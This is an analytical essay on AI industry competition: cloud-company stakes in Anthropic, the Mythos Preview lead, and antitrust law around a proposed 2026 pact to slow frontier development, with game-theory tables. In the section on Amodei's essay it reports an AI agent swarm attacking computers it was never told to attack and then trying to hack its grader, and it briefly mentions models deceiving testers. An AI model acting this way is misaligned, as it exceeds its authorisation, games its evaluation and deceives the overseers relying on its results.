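By the time Anthropic sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026, Amazon had invested about $18bn and Google about $33bn, according to Lichtenberg. Amazon owned 14.6 per cent of the company and Google 13.4 per cent, but neither stake carries votes. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) shows that a company owned by Anthropic's seven founders holds 50.1 per cent of the general voting power, while a trust whose members have no financial interest in Anthropic can elect a majority of the directors.

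Amazon and Google are both below the 25 per cent threshold in Ramzanali's draft. Amazon would hold 23.6 per cent even if it exchanged all its convertible loans for shares. But the draft also covers some smaller stakes that bring information or influence. Anthropic acknowledges that the cloud companies can see its prices and commercial terms on their platforms. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can also tie $30bn of its funding to revenue targets. A regulator could reasonably argue that the draft covers both investments.

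### Whether the investments made suppliers friendlier

Shares in a developer give a cloud company some reason not to harm it. Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon booked $16.8bn of pre-tax gains on its Anthropic investment in the first quarter of 2026 alone. In the earlier example, a cloud company increased its annual profit by $100m when it refused to supply a rival developer. Suppose it also owns a fraction $k$ of the rival, and the refusal reduces the rival's profit by $L$. Refusing then pays only when

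$$s \cdot R \cdot m_d > C \cdot m_c + kL$$

If the rival loses $400m of profit and the cloud company owns 14 per cent of it, refusing costs the cloud company another $56m, which cuts its gain from $100m to $44m. With a 25 per cent stake, it would break even. If compute is scarce, the cloud company still gains $344m by refusing. Minority stakes like Amazon's and Google's therefore weaken the motive for foreclosure but do not remove it.

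Separation would remove it, and a start-up with no investment from a cloud company would benefit most. Anthropic already had two large suppliers with billions of dollars at stake in its success, so its experience is a poor guide to how cloud companies would treat such a start-up.

### Could Anthropic have led without cloud money?

Anthropic owned no cloud and designed none of the main chips it used, yet it trained a model ahead of any that Google, which owns a cloud and designs its own chips, was known to have. A company evidently doesn't need to own the lower layers of the stack to take the lead. Owning them may still be a big advantage, since we can't tell from one exception how much integration usually helps.

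Anthropic's explanation of the improvement also suggests a cause other than hardware. Its in-house version of Epoch AI's index, which measures overall capability, had been rising steadily, and with Mythos Preview it rose between 1.9 and 4.3 times as fast, depending on where the comparison starts. Anthropic attributes the gains it could identify to specific discoveries that its researchers made without much help from AI. Outsiders have to take most of this on trust because Anthropic keeps the details secret, although it gave some reviewers more information. If Anthropic is right, the lead came from ideas that a separation rule would not have taken away.

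Developers still need compute to make use of their ideas, however. Anthropic's staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, but the company calculated that this would less than double its overall pace, partly because researchers have to test promising ideas at scale. To double the pace through productivity alone, the gain would have to be roughly ten times larger. A developer that rents its compute can therefore get ahead with better ideas, but it can't go long without the company that provides it.

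The money is a more serious problem for the claim that Anthropic led independently. If Ramzanali's draft had been law since 2023, Anthropic would probably have lost most of the $10.55bn that the FTC recorded, as well as its discounted compute, since the draft bans free credits and volume discounts. Other investors might have replaced the money. They were willing to by November 2026, when the public share sale raised $81.3bn, but by then Anthropic was already one of the world's most valuable companies. Barnett raises the same uncertainty about OpenAI's early years, and Anthropic's success doesn't resolve it.

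If the law had instead taken effect on the day of the announcement, Amazon and Google would have had to sell either their clouds or both their own AI laboratories and their shares in Anthropic. Anthropic would have kept the model, its staff and its compute contracts, and its lead would have been just as long.

Separation might even have lengthened the lead. The FTC's staff found that some partnerships gave cloud companies access to intellectual property related to the developers' most advanced models, and let the partners place engineers in each other's companies. Competition officials worry about this because it helps a large company copy a smaller one. But when the smaller company is ahead, copying also helps others catch up. How much Google or Amazon learned from Anthropic this way is unknown.

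### How long the lead lasted

Anthropic's staff used the model for six weeks before the public heard about it. A model typically holds first place on Epoch AI's capability index for about seven weeks, so outsiders could have missed almost all of an ordinary lead. They learned about this one because Anthropic published a system card for the model, the first time it had done so for a model it was not putting on general sale.

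Anthropic expected other developers to reach similar abilities before long. In June it still led commercially, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026), though Axios thought the lead could be short because Google planned to raise $80bn for its AI build-out. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored two points higher on Epoch AI's index than Claude Fable 5.1, a later Anthropic model. If Fable 5.1 is at least as capable as Mythos Preview, which seems likely, OpenAI had caught up with Mythos Preview in overall ability within about five months of the announcement.

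If the usual gap of about four months held here, a model with freely downloadable weights would have matched Mythos Preview around August. This extrapolation is weakest for hacking, the skill that mattered most, because the index combines many abilities and Mythos Preview may have been further ahead in hacking than in general. A competitor's score of 83 per cent on CyberGym, with a date, would be much better evidence.

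The time competitors take to match one model is also a poor measure of whether they catch up with its developer, which keeps improving its models in the meantime. When Anthropic later released Claude Fable 5, Mowshowitz thought it was very obviously the best model (*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). The September scores suggest that OpenAI then caught up or moved slightly ahead. But those scores compare public models, so they leave out Anthropic's Mythos line, which customers must apply to use.

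Anthropic also restricts how competitors can use the models it releases. Mowshowitz reports that Fable 5 has countermeasures to stop competitors from using it for advanced research relevant to training frontier models. A law based on Cotra's proposal would have to forbid such restrictions. Splitting Anthropic's suppliers from their own laboratories would leave them in place, although a cloud company that restricted the use of its chips in the same way would be accused of foreclosure.

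### A head start for defenders or a private power

The episode can look reassuring. *excerpts and notes on mythos model card*, a post on GreaterWrong (a mirror of online rationalist forums), interprets Anthropic as reasoning that similar models would soon be widely available, and that better AI will eventually favour defence because defenders can find and repair the flaws first. On that view, the priority was to use a short lead before it disappeared. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar likewise recommend giving hacking abilities to defenders first, which is roughly what Project Glasswing did.

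They also want legislators, officials and outside auditors to oversee dangerous capabilities, and the episode looks worse by that standard. Anthropic, a private company, consulted American officials but decided for itself which organisations mattered most. A hospital or foreign central bank that Anthropic had not approved could not, at any price, buy the best tool for checking software written only for its own use. It would still benefit when the Linux Foundation or Microsoft repaired software that everyone uses, which is a good argument for starting with those organisations.

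Several of the named partners, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Broadcom, owned shares in Anthropic by November. This doesn't mean that Anthropic favoured them, since they make much of the technology that attackers would target, and any sensible list would include several of them. A public authority might well have chosen the same companies, but it would have had to explain why it left others out. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body might eventually take over this kind of work.

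Anthropic also knew about thousands of software flaws that nobody had yet repaired. Mowshowitz points out in *Claude Mythos* that the company could in theory have exploited them. People who study AI-enabled coups worry about this sort of exclusive access, which Anthropic had for several weeks before the public knew about it. Amazon and Google could not have stopped Anthropic through their shares, which carry no votes. They had more power over it as suppliers, but could have used that power only if they had noticed what Anthropic was doing on their computers.

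Both interpretations fit the facts, because a company can briefly have sole control of something dangerous. The reassuring one depends on the lead being short and on Anthropic behaving well, and we can't infer from Anthropic's behaviour how other companies would act. The choice of case is also a problem. People can study Mythos Preview because its developer announced it, and a developer that meant to misuse such a model would have had a strong reason to keep it secret.

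## The 2026 dispute over letting AI companies agree to slow down

Anthropic decided by itself to hold back Mythos Preview. In September 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that the leading developers agree to improve their models more slowly. Antitrust law normally forbids such an agreement, and a competition lawyer would call it a cartel, but someone worried about one company getting far ahead might want it.

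### From an essay to a lawsuit

By June, Anthropic had raised the possibility of a coordinated, verified pause. Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent one. In July, senior employees of several leading developers signed a statement about the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. The signatories asked the American government to support a global effort to slow automated AI research. More than 1,100 people signed, including Amodei, according to The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter.

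On 12 September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was doing more of the work of building its successors. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and the software platform Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computers that nobody had told them to attack, then tried to hack the system grading them. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. Both reasons concern people losing control of AI, not high prices or a coup.

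His plan had three steps:

1. Every frontier developer gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Antitrust law might forbid the second step. Amodei wrote that the government would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, Associated Press, 2026).

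Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with Amodei the same day. Constantin (2026) reports in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that Altman also promised to match the commitment on evaluators. Two days later, Altman said that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed the next day that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

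On 18 September four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the four companies that make them in a federal court in California. They want to represent subscribers nationwide, and they ask for triple damages and an order against the alleged agreement. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, notes that the complaint relies only on public statements and press reports, with no leaked documents or confidential witnesses. No ruling had been reported by early December.

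The companies found little support in Washington. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said "there is no world" in which he would give them an antitrust exemption, and President Trump rejected the calls for regulation. On 29 September, Trump and six AI companies instead signed the voluntary White House commitment (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

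By October the companies had asked both Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Such an exemption would allow much more than a waiver for conversations. The "moat" in the title is business slang for whatever keeps competitors out.

### What competitors may agree on

Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Unlike the monopolisation rule in the Google cases, it applies even to companies without a monopoly, so two small bakeries would break it by agreeing on the price of bread. Courts treat price-fixing and agreements to limit output as illegal *per se*, so a plaintiff only has to prove that the agreement exists. They judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits.

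Antitrust law can still apply to an agreement to slow development, even though the agreement limits quality instead of quantity. In 1969 the Department of Justice sued the big American carmakers for allegedly conspiring to delay pollution controls, and they settled without admitting the allegation. In 2026 the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre, told the antitrust agencies to ask whether a collaboration is likely to restrict output, coordinate prices, exclude rivals or suppress innovation. An agreed slowdown is intended to do something very close to suppressing innovation.

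An agreement among AI companies to slow down would be hard to defend under antitrust law on safety grounds. The National Society of Professional Engineers barred its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1978. Under the rule of reason, a defendant can't argue that competition itself is harmful, and anyone who believes that has to persuade Congress. The argument for slowing down together is that competition makes AI dangerous, which is the kind of argument the Court rejected.

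Joint safety standards are easier to defend. Courts usually accept a standard when experts set it on technical grounds, through a fair process, and companies can still compete to exceed it. But makers of steel electrical conduit once packed a standards meeting with new members to vote down plastic conduit, and the Supreme Court upheld a verdict against one of them in 1988.

The table applies these rules to some hypothetical AI agreements. No court has ruled on any of them.

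| Agreement | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| Share methods for testing whether a model can hack | Rule of reason, probably lawful |
| Publish a safety standard that any developer can adopt | Rule of reason, probably lawful |
| Release no model until it passes the same outside test | Rule of reason, outcome uncertain |
| Refuse to deal with developers that reject the standard | Risky, because it could shut out newcomers |
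| Train no larger model for six months | Very risky, possibly illegal *per se* |

The subscribers still have to prove an agreement. They say the companies proposed, accepted and confirmed it in public, and treat Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the risk. But the public statements that Huamani and Stan report contain no agreed speed, date or delayed model. Amodei also wrote that some forms of coordination would need government support, which sounds more like a request for permission than a deal. Lehane's remark about several weeks of joint work could help the subscribers more, depending on what the work was.

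Damages would be even harder to win. METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled, so it is difficult to show that customers have already lost money because of a slowdown. An order against a future slowdown would not require proof of past losses.

### What an exemption or guidance would do

Congress could pass an exemption that protects specified conversations or agreements from government and private lawsuits. It could require the companies to let officials attend their meetings, keep minutes and avoid discussing prices. A wider exemption would protect more safety work but also make it easier for the companies to collude.

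Official guidance is easier to issue. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and security, suggests that the Department of Justice and the FTC could announce that they will judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. But guidance doesn't bind courts or private plaintiffs, so the four subscribers could have sued even if both agencies had approved everything.

ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026) propose restoring and building on the information-sharing safe harbour in the agencies' 1996 health care policy. That safe harbour covered price and wage surveys run by a third party, using data more than three months old from at least five providers, with none contributing more than 25 per cent of any statistic. These conditions fit frontier AI badly because the lawsuit names only four companies and three months can be a developer's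 whole lead. They also would not cover a warning that a new model learned last week to deceive its testers, although such a warning is useful because it is recent and specific.

Federal law already allows some cooperation between companies. A 1984 law, since extended, requires courts to judge joint research under the rule of reason and limits damages if the companies notify the government, though it hardly fits an agreement not to do research. The Defense Production Act lets the government sponsor some voluntary agreements and protects companies that follow them. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller, an antitrust lawyer, thinks the companies have more room for joint safety work than one might conclude from the argument over a waiver.

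An American waiver would not protect the companies in Europe, and Constantin notes that they have nobody there to ask for one. Since 2004, companies in the European Union have mostly had to judge for themselves whether an agreement is lawful.

### Why two companies race

Suppose two equally good developers, A and B, share a market worth 100 in profit. Each can race or slow down. If both do the same, they get 50 each, but if only one races, it gets 80 and the other gets 20. The chance of a disaster that wipes out both companies' profits is 10 per cent if both slow down, 20 per cent if only one races and 30 per cent if both race. The table shows expected profits, with A's first.

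| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | 45, 45 | 16, 64 |
| A races | 64, 16 | 35, 35 |

A and B each earn more by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and earn 35. Each would earn 45 if both slowed down, but a company that slows down alone earns 16. This is the best reply to critics who ask why the companies don't simply stop.

If B slows down, A prefers to race as long as

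$$(1-p_1)\,w > (1-p_0)\,\tfrac{1}{2}$$

where $w$ is the lone racer's share of the market, $p_1$ the risk of disaster with one racer, and $p_0$ the risk with none. With the other numbers unchanged, A would slow down if $p_1$ were above about 44 per cent, or if racing alone won it less than about 56 per cent of the market. A rule like Cotra's, which would make a developer sell its best in-house model, might lower $w$ enough to matter.

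With a small change, the same game describes an ordinary cartel. Suppose the risk of disaster is always 10 per cent, so slowing down makes nobody safer, but racing costs each company 10 in research spending. If both slow down, they still earn 45 each, and if both race, they earn 35 each. A lone racer earns 62 and its competitor 18. The two companies want an agreement almost as much as before, but now only because it saves them money. Their wanting a slowdown is therefore poor evidence that it would make anyone safer.

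### What separation does to the game

If separation gave more developers fair access to compute, an agreement to slow down would have to bind more companies. Suppose, as in the first example, that each company that races wins four times as much of the market as each company that slows down. The risk of disaster still rises from 10 per cent when no company races to 30 per cent when all of them do, and each additional racer adds the same amount.

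| Developers | Profit each if all slow down | Profit of a lone racer | Gain from breaking the agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 45 | 64 | 42% |
| 4 | 22.5 | 48.6 | 116% |
| 8 | 11.3 | 31.8 | 183% |

With more developers, each has a smaller market share to lose and more customers to win from the others by breaking an agreement. Cartels with many members tend to collapse for this reason, which helps customers but would make a voluntary slowdown harder to sustain. If separation instead left Google's laboratory with so little money and so few chips that it dropped out, the remaining developers would find it easier to agree, whether for safety or profit.

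Fear of retaliation could hold an agreement together without a court. Suppose the game repeats, and after any breach everyone races for good. Let $\delta$ be the weight a company gives to profit in the next round compared with this one. Keeping the agreement pays if

$$\delta \ge \frac{\text{lone racer's profit} - \text{profit if all slow down}}{\text{lone racer's profit} - \text{profit if all race}}$$

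This is 0.66 with two developers and 0.84 with four. Evaluators inside each company would help because they could report a breach within weeks. Rounds would then be short, and the next round would matter almost as much as the current one. But if a single round of secret racing could produce a decisive capability, there might be no next round in which to retaliate.

Independent cloud companies might help check compliance with a slowdown agreement, since they can see how much compute each customer uses. Without models of their own, they would have no competitive reason to spy on those customers. But they would still earn more if the developers kept racing. And if the developers jointly asked them to cap everyone's chips, a court could treat the cloud companies as part of a cartel.

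### Whether a slowdown would freeze the lead

The game starts with equal companies, but real agreements would usually start with one ahead. In the earlier example, AI speeds up two developers' research tenfold, the leader's from 1 January and the competitor's from 1 April. The effect of an agreement on the gap between them, measured in months of ordinary progress, would depend heavily on the limit it set.

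| Limit from 1 January | Gap on 1 April |
|---|---|
| None | 30 months |
| The leader alone waits 14 days before using its new AI for research | about 26 months |
| Neither goes faster than twice the ordinary speed | 6 months |
| Neither goes faster than the ordinary speed | 3 months |
| Neither goes beyond the leader's level on 1 January | 0 |

An equal speed limit freezes the leader's position, as critics fear. The leader stays three months ahead for as long as the limit lasts, and customers wait longer for better models. But without a limit the gap would be ten times as large, so someone worried about a coup could reasonably prefer the limit. A ceiling on capability would let the competitor catch up completely, but nobody could buy a better model until the ceiling rose.

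Anthropic said in November that it would not use a new frontier model for research on improving future models' capabilities during the first 14 days after training it. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the offer so inadequate that he is nearly speechless. Even over the six more generations he assumes for the sake of argument, the waits would total only 84 days. Still, a company that promised much more while its rivals did not would be choosing the worst outcome in the game.

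All these limits depend on compliance, so an agreement that nobody can check could be worse than no agreement. If the leader secretly went ten times faster while the competitor kept to the ordinary speed instead of using its own AI to speed up, the gap would be 30 months on 1 April and 57 months on 1 July.

### A cartel or a safeguard

Amodei wrote that pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead". To a competition lawyer, this comes close to admitting that pacing would restrain competition, since today's leaders would keep their customers and face less pressure to improve quickly. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse but also propose a way to structure safety talks until Washington takes the lead. Altman was backing Amodei three weeks after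 he warned in August that fear of AI could lead people to give up too much liberty and leave control in too few hands (Wheatley, 2026, *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered*).

The subscribers don't dispute the danger, and their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, says AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between powerful companies control its safety. They accept that each company may slow down on its own, and that all of them may ask Congress for rules or an exemption. They object to the companies making the rules themselves, which would also let a handful of executives decide who may build what.

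The companies' defenders can answer that competition does not account for most of the harm, because a disaster would hurt people who have never paid for a chatbot, and their losses are not reflected in the companies' profits. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that joint testing, shared information and pooled resources could reduce catastrophic risks, and that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter even clearly beneficial cooperation. Close races also leave less time for safety, as Cotra warned.

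That is a good case for limiting the race, but not for letting the competing companies set the limit in private. A law that put the same limit on every developer would not be an agreement between competitors, so it would need no waiver, and subscribers could not sue companies for obeying it. Lawmakers could also choose a ceiling instead of a speed limit that preserves the developers' current ranking. In November, Amodei (2026) himself asked for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. His proposal included risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to stop AI from fully taking over its own development, and broader pacing. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that OpenAI also wants to pace development.

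The leading companies would still lobby over the details, and could ask for tests that only they can afford. A law that bound only American developers would also leave Chinese developers free to continue. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, but Chinese models are only about seven months behind on Epoch AI's index. Unless his third step succeeded, a slowdown that long could let a Chinese developer take the lead, and neither American antitrust law nor an American limit on the pace of development could reach it.
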